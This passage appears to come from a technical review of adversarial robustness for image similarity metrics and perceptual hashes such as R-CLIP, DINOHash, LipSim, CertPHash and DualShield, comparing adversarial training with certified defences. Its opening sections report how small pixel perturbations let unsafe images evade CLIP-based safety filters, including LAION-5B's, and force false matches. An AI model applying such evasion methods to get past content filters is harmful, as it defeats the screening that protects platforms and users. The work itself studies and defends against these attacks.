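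The unsafe-image filter gives each query the label of its nearest neighbour among 1,500 stored images: 500 neutral, 500 pornographic, and 500 suggestive ones that serve as a buffer between the two. The attacker knows the network but not the stored images, so the attacker changes an unsafe picture's pixel values by at most eight grey levels to move its descriptor towards those of 16 neutral pictures outside the stored set. The detection rate for unsafe pictures falls from 91.6% to 4.2% with CLIP, from 95.6% to 5.4% with DreamSim, and from 92.2% to 75.0% with R-CLIP with FARE. Among the existing metrics, R-LPIPS has the highest detection rate under attack, at 35.2%.

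The filter is weaker against an attacker who wants to get harmless pictures flagged. R-CLIP correctly labels 88.6% of neutral pictures before such an attack. After the attack, it labels 50.6% correctly and 34.2% as unsafe.

Croce and colleagues also attacked the filter used to screen LAION-5B, a very large public image dataset, for unsafe pictures. The filter is a small classifier on top of CLIP. It detects 99.6% of unsafe pictures without an attack, 28.2% when the attacker knows only the CLIP part, and none when the attacker knows the whole filter. Rejecting a picture if either this filter or R-CLIP flags it raises detection under the CLIP-only attack to 91.0%. However, when an attacker alters harmless pictures to get them rejected under this rule, only 9.3% pass.

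None of these tests fixes a false-match rate, so they don't show how R-CLIP would perform as a copy detector with a large registry. Its lower scores on clean landmark images suggest that its descriptors are worse than CLIP's at separating some different images.

### Why agreement with people rose

Making a model robust usually lowers its accuracy, and R-CLIP is less accurate than CLIP at classifying photographs. FARE lowers CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 71.8% to 62.6%, and its average on 13 other datasets from 71.6% to 60.2%. But it raises CLIP's agreement with human judgments on both NIGHTS and BAPPS.

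Extra training on ImageNet is unlikely to explain the improvement, even though many of the NIGHTS prompts use ImageNet categories. CLIP's score rises by 3.5 points on triplets from those categories and by 3.2 on the rest. Also, without perturbations, FARE's loss would start at exactly zero because the two copies of the network start out identical. Training would then have nothing to correct, so the improvement must come from the perturbations.

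Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that imperceptible changes can easily alter, making the descriptor rely more on features that people also use, such as shape. As evidence, they started from a nearly uniform grey image and adjusted its pixels until its descriptor matched that of a given photograph. With CLIP, the result looks like noise, although its cosine similarity to the photograph is 0.99 on average. With R-CLIP, the result shows recognisable objects, colours and sometimes text. Measured with DINO, which was not used to make these images, the average similarity to the photographs is 0.07 for the CLIP reconstructions and 0.43 for the R-CLIP ones.

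This can also explain the loss in classification. Telling two breeds of dog apart may depend on fine texture that a small perturbation can change, whereas the judgments in NIGHTS depend more on pose, layout and the number of objects. If so, a model that already relies on these broader features should gain little. DINO starts three points above CLIP on NIGHTS and gains only 0.7 points. CLIP's advantage from FARE also disappears once Croce and colleagues tune both models on NIGHTS, with clean scores of 95.4% without FARE and 95.3% with it.

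The gain also doesn't extend to every kind of similarity judgment. On THINGS, a set of triplets in which people pick the odd one out by category, CLIP scores 50.7%, the FARE version 51.2% and the TeCoA version 48.1%.

### DINOHash: a stable binary code

DINOHash applies nearly the same idea to a hash. It reduces DINOv2's 768 numbers to 96 uncorrelated ones and keeps only their signs. After their first loss collapsed, Singhi and colleagues also used the original model's output as the target:

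L(x) = CE(h(x + δ), h₀(x)) + 500 · CE(h(x), h₀(x)).

Here h and h₀ are the 96 numbers that the new and original models produce, before DINOHash reduces them to signs. The first term keeps the perturbed image's bits the same as the original hash, and the second does the same for the clean image. FARE has no separate clean term, but Singhi and colleagues found that adding one made training converge faster. They trained for 20,000 steps on batches of 256 AI-generated images, with ten APGD steps per image and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

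DINOHash's results under attack are hard to interpret because its score rises from 62.0% at a perturbation budget of 4/255 to 64.8% at 8/255. Apple's NeuralHash scores 0.1% and 0.0% at the same budgets. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the true worst-case score can't rise with the budget. The search must have missed stronger perturbations at 8/255, unless the two tests used different images.

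The paper also doesn't define the score. If it is the share of matching bits, the average attacked image differs from its original in about 36 of the 96 bits. Singhi and colleagues calculate false-match rates by treating each bit as a fair coin toss. At a rate of 10⁻⁷ per pair, their formula allows only 22 differing bits, so most attacked copies would not be matched. If the score is the share of images that still match, it depends on a threshold that the paper doesn't give for this test.

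Singhi and colleagues argue that hashes are inherently harder to attack than classifiers because an attacker has to flip at least half of the bits. But at the threshold just described, flipping 23 of the 96 bits is enough to evade a match. They also say that encrypting the registry makes forced matches impossible, but an attacker who has a copy of the target picture and the public model can compute the target's hash without the registry.

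In the DINOHash paper's own test with crops, strong compression, filters and overlaid text, DINOHash kept more bits unchanged than NeuralHash and two watermarks. The test and training images came from the same collection of AI-generated pictures. DINOHash did much worse in the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, which uses product photographs and measures false matches instead of assuming that hash bits behave like coin tosses. At a false-match rate of 10⁻⁷ per pair, it detected 23.7% of edited copies, compared with 49.5% for PDQ and 65.0% for a DINOv2 model of the same size as the one DINOHash started from.

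Adversarial training may not be the main cause of DINOHash's lower detection rate. Shortening a descriptor to a binary code also lowers detection. The smaller DINOv2 model's rate drops from 61.2% to 51.9% when its descriptor is reduced to 256 bits. DINOHash has only 96 bits and was trained on a different kind of picture. Testing a 96-bit DINOv2 hash made without adversarial training on the same photographs would show how much making the hash more stable lowers detection.

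### What the training cannot promise

Adversarial training searches for perturbations up to a set size and makes a model more stable against the ones it finds. Stability declines as the allowed size grows. R-CLIP correctly classifies 42.3% of ImageNet photographs under attack at two grey levels and 23.4% at four. On NIGHTS, large enough perturbations reduce even the more stable TeCoA version's score to zero.

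Training a metric against one kind of change only partly protects it against others. R-CLIP, which was trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, scores 19.0% on BAPPS under the ℓ∞ attack but 6.0% under the ℓ2 attack. Rotations and shifts still need separate tests, and small shifts may also require changes to the network. Small changes that matter, such as an altered face, need separate tests too, since neither Croce and colleagues nor Singhi and colleagues tested them.

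A better attack may also succeed where the one in the test failed. Croce and colleagues checked for this by running their attack for 1,000 steps instead of 100. R-CLIP's NIGHTS score stayed at 74.3% under ℓ∞ attack and fell only from 66.1% to 65.6% under ℓ2 attack. An attack that uses no gradients, with 5,000 attempts per image, found no further failures. These results are good evidence that the scores are close to the true worst case, but they don't prove that any particular image is safe. Certified methods aim to provide that proof.

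Singhi and colleagues tried DISCO, a published defence, before settling on adversarial training. Earlier work had described a specialised attack as the strongest against DISCO, but ordinary PGD broke the defence easily.

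## Proving that a match cannot be changed by a small perturbation

A certificate proves that no perturbation smaller than a stated size, the certified radius, can change a decision. It covers every attack within that radius, whereas test scores can vary greatly between attacks. For example, when each pixel value can change by up to 0.03, ordinary PGD lowers the NIGHTS score of the 1-Lipschitz metric LipSim from 85.6% to 75.3%, while APGD lowers it to 15.2%.

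Researchers have tried three main ways to get such a proof for image matching. LipSim limits how much each layer of a network can change its output, CertPHash calculates how much the hash of a particular image could change, and DualShield takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image.

### Building the limit into the network

If no layer of a network moves its output further than its input moves, the whole network can't either. For LipSim, Ghazanfari and colleagues took such a layer from Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*:

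φ(x) = x − 2W T⁻¹ σ(Wᵀx + b).

W and b are learned weights and offsets, and σ sets negative values to zero. T is a diagonal matrix whose entry Tᵢᵢ is the sum of the absolute values in row i of WᵀW.

The formula is easiest to understand when x and W are single numbers. T is then w², so

φ(x) = x − (2/w) σ(wx + b).

Where wx + b is negative, the second term is zero and the slope is 1. Where wx + b is positive, the slope is 1 − 2 = −1. The layer therefore folds the number line at one point, like a strip of paper. Folding can bring two points closer together but can't move them further apart.

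With more dimensions, the layer multiplies a small change in x by I − 2WT⁻¹DWᵀ, where D has a 1 on its diagonal for each positive input to σ and a 0 for each negative input. The row sums make T large enough that the symmetric matrix WT⁻¹DWᵀ has eigenvalues between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of I − 2WT⁻¹DWᵀ are therefore between −1 and 1, so the layer cannot make any change larger.

This proof covers the formula, but the code may differ from it. In October 2023, Araujo and colleagues published a correction to their code, which used a version of the layer with extra learned scaling factors. The code added 0.000001 to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which meant the layer was no longer 1-Lipschitz. In the corrected results, the share of small test photographs that their largest classifier could certify at an ℓ2 radius of 1 fell from 27.3% to about 21%. LipSim's published formula leaves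 out the scaling factors, but anyone relying on a certificate should check the code as well as the formula.

The distance bound derived earlier also requires descriptors of length 1, but dividing each descriptor by its length can break the Lipschitz property. For example, the vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are 0.14 apart, but 1.41 apart after rescaling. LipSim instead projects its output onto the unit ball, which shortens vectors longer than 1 to length 1 and leaves shorter ones unchanged. Projection never moves two vectors further apart, but the result has length 1 only if the original vector had length at least 1. LipSim therefore adds a learned offset to every output to lengthen it before projection, and gives no answer if the length is still below 1, which never happened on NIGHTS. A system with a match threshold could require a length of at least 1 + ε before projection, because a perturbation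 of length ε can shorten the vector by up to ε.

### LipSim's training and scores

LipSim can't reuse DreamSim's networks because they aren't 1-Lipschitz, so Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a new network, with 20 convolutional and 7 fully connected layers, to copy DreamSim's descriptors for ImageNet photographs. They also trained it to give the same descriptor after random changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation. They then added the projection and tuned the network on NIGHTS with the same kind of margin loss as DreamSim.

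The next table shows the effect of the margin. A triplet counts toward a certified score if LipSim agrees with people on it and no perturbation of the reference up to the given ℓ2 length can change LipSim's choice.

| Margin | Clean score | Certified at 36/255 (0.14) | Certified at 72/255 (0.28) | Certified at 108/255 (0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 65.4% | 43.7% | 21.1% |
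| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

A larger margin moves the two candidates' distances further apart, which raises the certified scores but somewhat reduces agreement with people. All three versions have clean scores well below DreamSim's 96.2%. On BAPPS, where the candidates are often almost equally far from the reference, the version with margin 0.5 has a clean score of 74.3% and certified scores of 31.2%, 15.1% and 6.8%.

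LipSim scores much higher under actual attacks than its certificates guarantee. The version with a clean score of 85.6% still scores 82.9% under an APGD attack of length 0.5, 72.2% at 2.0 and 61.8% at 3.0. Its certified score is 11.2% at 0.42, so it can be at most 11.2% at 0.5. The true worst-case score at 0.5 therefore lies between the certified score and 82.9%. Part of the gap arises because the certificate allows for every layer passing on a change at full size, which may never happen in all layers at once.

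Adversarial training gives better results under attack than LipSim. The R-CLIP model that Croce and colleagues tuned on NIGHTS scores 95.3% on clean images and 81.6% under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 3, the latter about 20 points above LipSim. The two tests may have used different image sizes, but the gap is large. LipSim's guarantee, however, also holds against attacks that have not been invented yet, and computing the certificate takes only the descriptors and a little arithmetic.

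There is less evidence that LipSim would work for search. In a test that labels photographs from ten ImageNet classes by their ten nearest neighbours, LipSim is right 85.3% of the time and DreamSim 99.0%, so LipSim evidently separates different subjects less well. Ghazanfari and colleagues show example retrieval queries from a set of 500 photographs, with the nearest neighbour before and after an attack of length 2.0. After the attack, LipSim sometimes returns a different picture with similar content. They report no retrieval scores and leave copy detection to future work.

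Copy detection would also need a match threshold τ that keeps false matches rare. With such a threshold for LipSim, an operator could calculate the certified radius of a match using the earlier formula, √(2τ) − √(2d₀).

### Following the bounds through the network

A proof can also work for a network that isn't 1-Lipschitz. In *CERTPHASH* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the hashes of PDQ or PhotoDNA. For each image, they calculated the range in which each output number must stay when the image changes slightly.

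The simplest way to calculate these ranges is interval bound propagation. Suppose a pixel value of 0.5 may change by up to 0.1, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A unit that computes 2x − 1 outputs a value between −0.2 and 0.2. Setting negative values to zero narrows this range to between 0 and 0.2, and a weight of 3 in the next layer widens it to between 0 and 0.6. Repeating these steps for each layer gives the ranges for the hash.

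The ranges from interval arithmetic are always valid, but they can be far too wide. For example, if two units both output x and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. But if x has a range of width 0.2, interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2, because it treats the two outputs as unrelated. Yang and colleagues also use a tighter method, CROWN, which bounds outputs above and below by linear functions of the input, so such terms can cancel.

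PhotoDNA's hash has 144 numbers, and the certificate adds up the most that each could change from its original value. If the total is at most the match threshold, no perturbation within the budget can evade the match. Yang and colleagues use a threshold of 1,800 on the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two hashes.

In an ordinary network, the ranges become too wide to prove anything, so the training has to keep them narrow. Its loss is

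L = L_evasion + λL_collision + μL_func.

- L_evasion is an upper bound on ‖f(x + δ) − y‖₁ over all permitted perturbations, where y is the hash that PDQ or PhotoDNA gives the image. Lowering it keeps the hashes of perturbed images close to the target.
- L_collision compares different images in a training batch. It is max(0, Δ − B), where Δ is the match threshold and B is a lower bound on the distance between their hashes when both images may be perturbed. It reaches zero once even the worst case is not a match.
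- L_func penalises wide ranges and unbalanced units early in training. Its weight μ falls gradually to zero while the budget grows from zero to its target.

The next table gives the share of 10,000 photographs for which the PhotoDNA version is certified against evasion. The adversarially trained network and CertPHash were both trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training | 2/255 per value | 4/255 per value | 8/255 per value |
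|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 97.4% | 40.7% | 0.01% |
| CertPHash | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A version trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15 is also certified for every photograph at 0.2. The near-zero rates for adversarial training mean only that the bounds are too wide to prove anything, not that an attack would succeed. But CertPHash also resisted actual attacks better. Attacks with perturbations of ℓ2 length 3.7 evaded the ordinary network for 89.2% of photographs, the adversarially trained one for 68.8% and CertPHash for 1.0%.

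CertPHash requires extra computation only during training. It took 5.9 hours to train on one data-centre graphics card, compared with 1.2 hours for ordinary training and 6.5 for adversarial training. These networks are small, with about 3 million weights, and the photographs are only 64 × 64 pixels. Training was still practical with 100 million weights, taking about three times as long per pass as ordinary training.

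### Certified, but at what false-match rate?

CertPHash's thresholds are loose. The ℓ1 distance between two lists of 144 numbers is at most √144 = 12 times their ℓ2 distance, so every pair within an ℓ2 distance of 150 falls within the ℓ1 threshold of 1,800, as do some pairs farther apart. For PDQ, Yang and colleagues allow 90 of the 256 bits to differ, while PDQ's specification suggests 30 or fewer. If the bits were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, two unrelated images would be within 90 bits of each other roughly once in a million comparisons. A query against a registry of ten million images would then return about ten false matches.

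The published tests don't show that the networks separate images well enough at these thresholds. Yang and colleagues report each hash's ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen copy scores better than a randomly chosen unrelated image. CertPHash averages 0.98 over 16 ordinary changes, compared with 0.92 for PDQ and 0.93 for PhotoDNA. A hash can score 0.98 and still have a false-match rate thousands of times too high for a large registry.

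When Sun and colleagues tested two CertPHash models, the PDQ version matched every unrelated pair and the PhotoDNA version matched 5.9% of them. Their test used a different threshold and different images from those in the CertPHash paper. The paper's PDQ results come from a network trained on handwritten digits, and if Sun and colleagues used that network on photographs, it may give all photographs nearly the same code. Such a hash would also have a perfect certificate against evasion, because changing a photograph would barely change its code.

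The certificate against forced matches is much more limited. The verifier works backwards from a hash to a set of inputs that includes every image that could produce a matching hash. If the sets for two images don't overlap, no image can match both. CertPHash achieves this for 95.4% of test images, but the images were all 28 × 28 handwritten digits, the network had only four layers, and the search covered only changes of up to 96 grey levels around each digit.

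That limit makes the result hard to interpret. If one digit has a white pixel where another has a black one, the two search ranges can't overlap at that pixel, whichever network is used. Yet the ordinary and adversarially trained networks scored 0%. The only evidence for photographs comes from attacks. Perturbations of length 10 to 11 forced matches for 89.8% of photographs with ordinary training, 21.7% with adversarial training and 18.7% with CertPHash.

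A certificate against evasion can also rule out some forced matches. Suppose two images match when their hashes differ by at most Δ bits. If no permitted perturbation moves an image's hash by more than Δ, the image can't be forced to match a reference whose hash is more than 2Δ away. With PDQ's 90-bit threshold, the starting distance must be above 180 bits, but unrelated images differ by only 128 on average. With a 30-bit threshold, the starting distance would only have to be above 60, which is true of almost all unrelated pairs. However, the certificate would be harder to prove, because perturbed hashes would have to stay within 30 bits of the original.

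### Why a vote over noisy copies gives a radius

Randomized smoothing works with an existing matcher and needs no knowledge of its layers. The service adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of the query, repeats this many times, and declares a match if most of the noisy copies match. Let p be the share that match. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. It follows in four steps:

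1. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖₂ in one direction. Along that direction, the copies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In the other directions, nothing changes.
2. The perturbation does the most damage if the matching copies all lie on the side that the cloud is leaving, up to some cut-off. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.) Since a share p lies below the cut-off, it must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre of the cloud.
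3. After the move, the centre is closer to the cut-off by ‖δ‖₂, so the share that still matches is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).
4. This is more than one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius is 0.32. After a perturbation of length 0.1, at least 81% of the noisy copies would still match.

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) earlier applied the same idea to a model's whole output instead of a yes-or-no decision. It computes the outputs for many noisy copies of an image and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of them. Suppose a ball of radius R around this centre would still contain more than half of the outputs after any permitted perturbation. The smallest ball for the perturbed image then has a radius of at most R and must share a point with the first ball, so their centres are at most 2R apart.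 Finding the exact centre is too hard in practice, and using an approximate one raises the limit to 3R.

The step through the shared point relies on the triangle inequality, which LPIPS and cosine distance don't satisfy. Both behave like squared distances. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance is 1 between neighbours but 4 between the ends. Kumar and Goldstein use a weaker inequality that allows for this, which raises the limit to 10R. With R = 0.05, the distance could move by as much as 0.5, which is too much for a match threshold of 0.30. Taking square roots first restores the triangle inequality but helps little, because a limit of 3√R becomes 9R after squaring.

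The experiment with LPIPS measured changes in an image generator's output, so it doesn't test matching. Smoothing and certifying took up to three minutes per example.

### DualShield

Sun and colleagues' DualShield defence smooths the match decision directly, so it doesn't need the triangle inequality. It adds noise to both the query and the reference, compares them with the existing hash, and takes a majority vote. The perturbation changes only the query, so the radius is still σΦ⁻¹(p).

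DualShield also alters each reference before its owner publishes it. Sun and colleagues call this hardening. An optimiser changes pixel values by up to 16 grey levels so that noisy and edited copies match the reference more reliably and unrelated images don't match it. The service stores the altered picture as the reference, and an attacker who downloads the published version starts from the same picture.

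The next table shows averages over eight learned hashes and descriptors. The attack rates are also averaged over ℓ2 budgets of 40, 90 and 180.

| Version | White-box evasion | Black-box evasion | Mean certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6% | 20.6% | – |
| Voting only | 43.8% | 18.0% | 0.252 |
| Voting and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% | 0.299 |

Hardening contributes a large part of the protection. Voting alone certifies a radius of 0.2 for only 69% of SSCD's pairs and 51% of NeuralHash's. With hardening, that radius is certified for every pair under all eight methods.

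The final radius of about 0.3 depends more on the test settings than on the hashes. Sun and colleagues used σ = 0.10 and estimated p from 5,000 noisy pairs, allowing a one-in-a-thousand chance of overestimating it. Even if all 5,000 pairs match, this only shows that p is at least 0.9986, which gives a radius of 0.2993. Seven of the eight methods average exactly this value. Reaching 0.6 with the same noise would take about seven billion pairs, all of them matching. Doubling σ would also double the maximum, but the noise is already about 25 grey levels per value, and more noise would make the picture harder to match.

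The attack budgets range from 40 to 180, about 130 to 600 times the certified radius of 0.3. With DualShield, the white-box evasion rate averages 0.1% at a budget of 40, 4.6% at 90 and 30.8% at 180, where it reaches 98.3% for one method. The listed attack settings don't include averaging over the noise, although the hardening step does average over it. An attack that did the same might succeed more often, and the certificate couldn't rule that out for changes larger than 0.3.

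DualShield's guarantee holds for a fixed reference and assumes that the service draws fresh noise for each comparison and that the attacker can't control this noise. Hardening also requires control over publication. A photo agency could alter new pictures before releasing them, but it can't protect pictures already in circulation this way. Platforms that look for known abuse images can't harden them either, because the platforms don't publish those images. Voting still works in both cases, but it gives the weaker results in the table's middle row.

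Some owners may also object to having their pictures altered. With C-PDQ, the hardened pictures are nearly identical to the originals, with an average SSIM of 0.987, where 1 means no difference. With DINOHash, the average is 0.700, and Sun and colleagues describe visible differences in texture.

Each decision by vote needs 5,100 noisy pairs, or 10,200 new descriptors, which would take about 28 seconds per reference at the speed given earlier for SSCD. A service could therefore run the vote only on a shortlist from an ordinary search. The certificate doesn't cover that search, so a perturbation could still prevent a match by keeping the right reference off the shortlist.

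Certificates for non-matches can also be useful, because an operator sees an image only after any attack has taken place. If the vote rejects the image with a certified radius of 0.3, no image within 0.3 of it would have matched either. The operator can conclude, with the stated statistical confidence, that the image is not a matching one altered by a perturbation that small. If the vote rejects an image without such a certificate, the operator could send it for review.

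### How large the certified changes are

All three methods use pixel values from 0 to 1, but their images differ in size, so the table gives each limit as a root-mean-square change in grey levels. Ghazanfari and colleagues don't state LipSim's image size, so its row uses an assumed size of 224 × 224.

| Certificate | Image size | Certified limit | Change per value in grey levels | Share of cases certified |
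|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipSim, choice between two images | 224 × 224 (assumed) | ℓ2 length 0.42 | 0.28 | 23.5% |
| DualShield, match | 512 × 512 | ℓ2 length 0.30 | 0.09 | nearly all |
| CertPHash, no evasion | 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length 0.20 | 0.46 | 100% |
| CertPHash, no evasion | 64 × 64 | ℓ∞ size 8/255 | up to 8 | 100% |

Rounding every pixel value in an image to a whole grey level causes a root-mean-square change of about 0.29 grey levels, which exceeds the LipSim and DualShield radii. Within DualShield's radius, an attacker could change about 5,800 of the image's 786,432 values by one grey level each, or a single value by 76. Compression at 35 dB changes values by about 4.5 grey levels, well beyond all three ℓ2 limits.

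CertPHash's ℓ∞ certificate covers much more. It holds when every value changes by up to eight grey levels in the worst direction, which can add up to an ℓ2 length of 3.5 even in a 64 × 64 image. It therefore covers the budgets of two, four and eight grey levels at which attacks on the learned descriptors succeeded in earlier tests. It doesn't necessarily cover compression at 35 dB, because a few values near sharp edges can change by more than eight levels.

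A certificate for a small image can also cover the larger upload it came from. Suppose the service shrinks a 512 × 512 picture to 64 × 64 by averaging blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. If no value in the upload changes by more than eight grey levels, no value in the small image does either. The ℓ2 norm of a change shrinks by at least a factor of eight, so a certified radius of 0.2 for the small image gives a radius of 1.6 for the upload. But the small image has lost most of the detail that could distinguish two similar pictures.

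None of these certificates covers cropping. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances compare images position by position, and when the service stretches a cropped picture back to its original size, almost every position holds different content. Even the one-pixel sideways shift in the earlier example has an ℓ2 length of about 19, roughly 45 times LipSim's largest radius in the table.

The two kinds of stability can differ greatly, as they do for SSCD. With DualShield, Sun and colleagues certified every SSCD pair at a radius of 0.2, and white-box evasion fell from 100% to 3.3%. But when they cropped each picture to 90% of its width and height, the share of missed copies rose from 2.0% to 79.3%. With a rotation of 2°, it rose from 1.3% to 69.0%.
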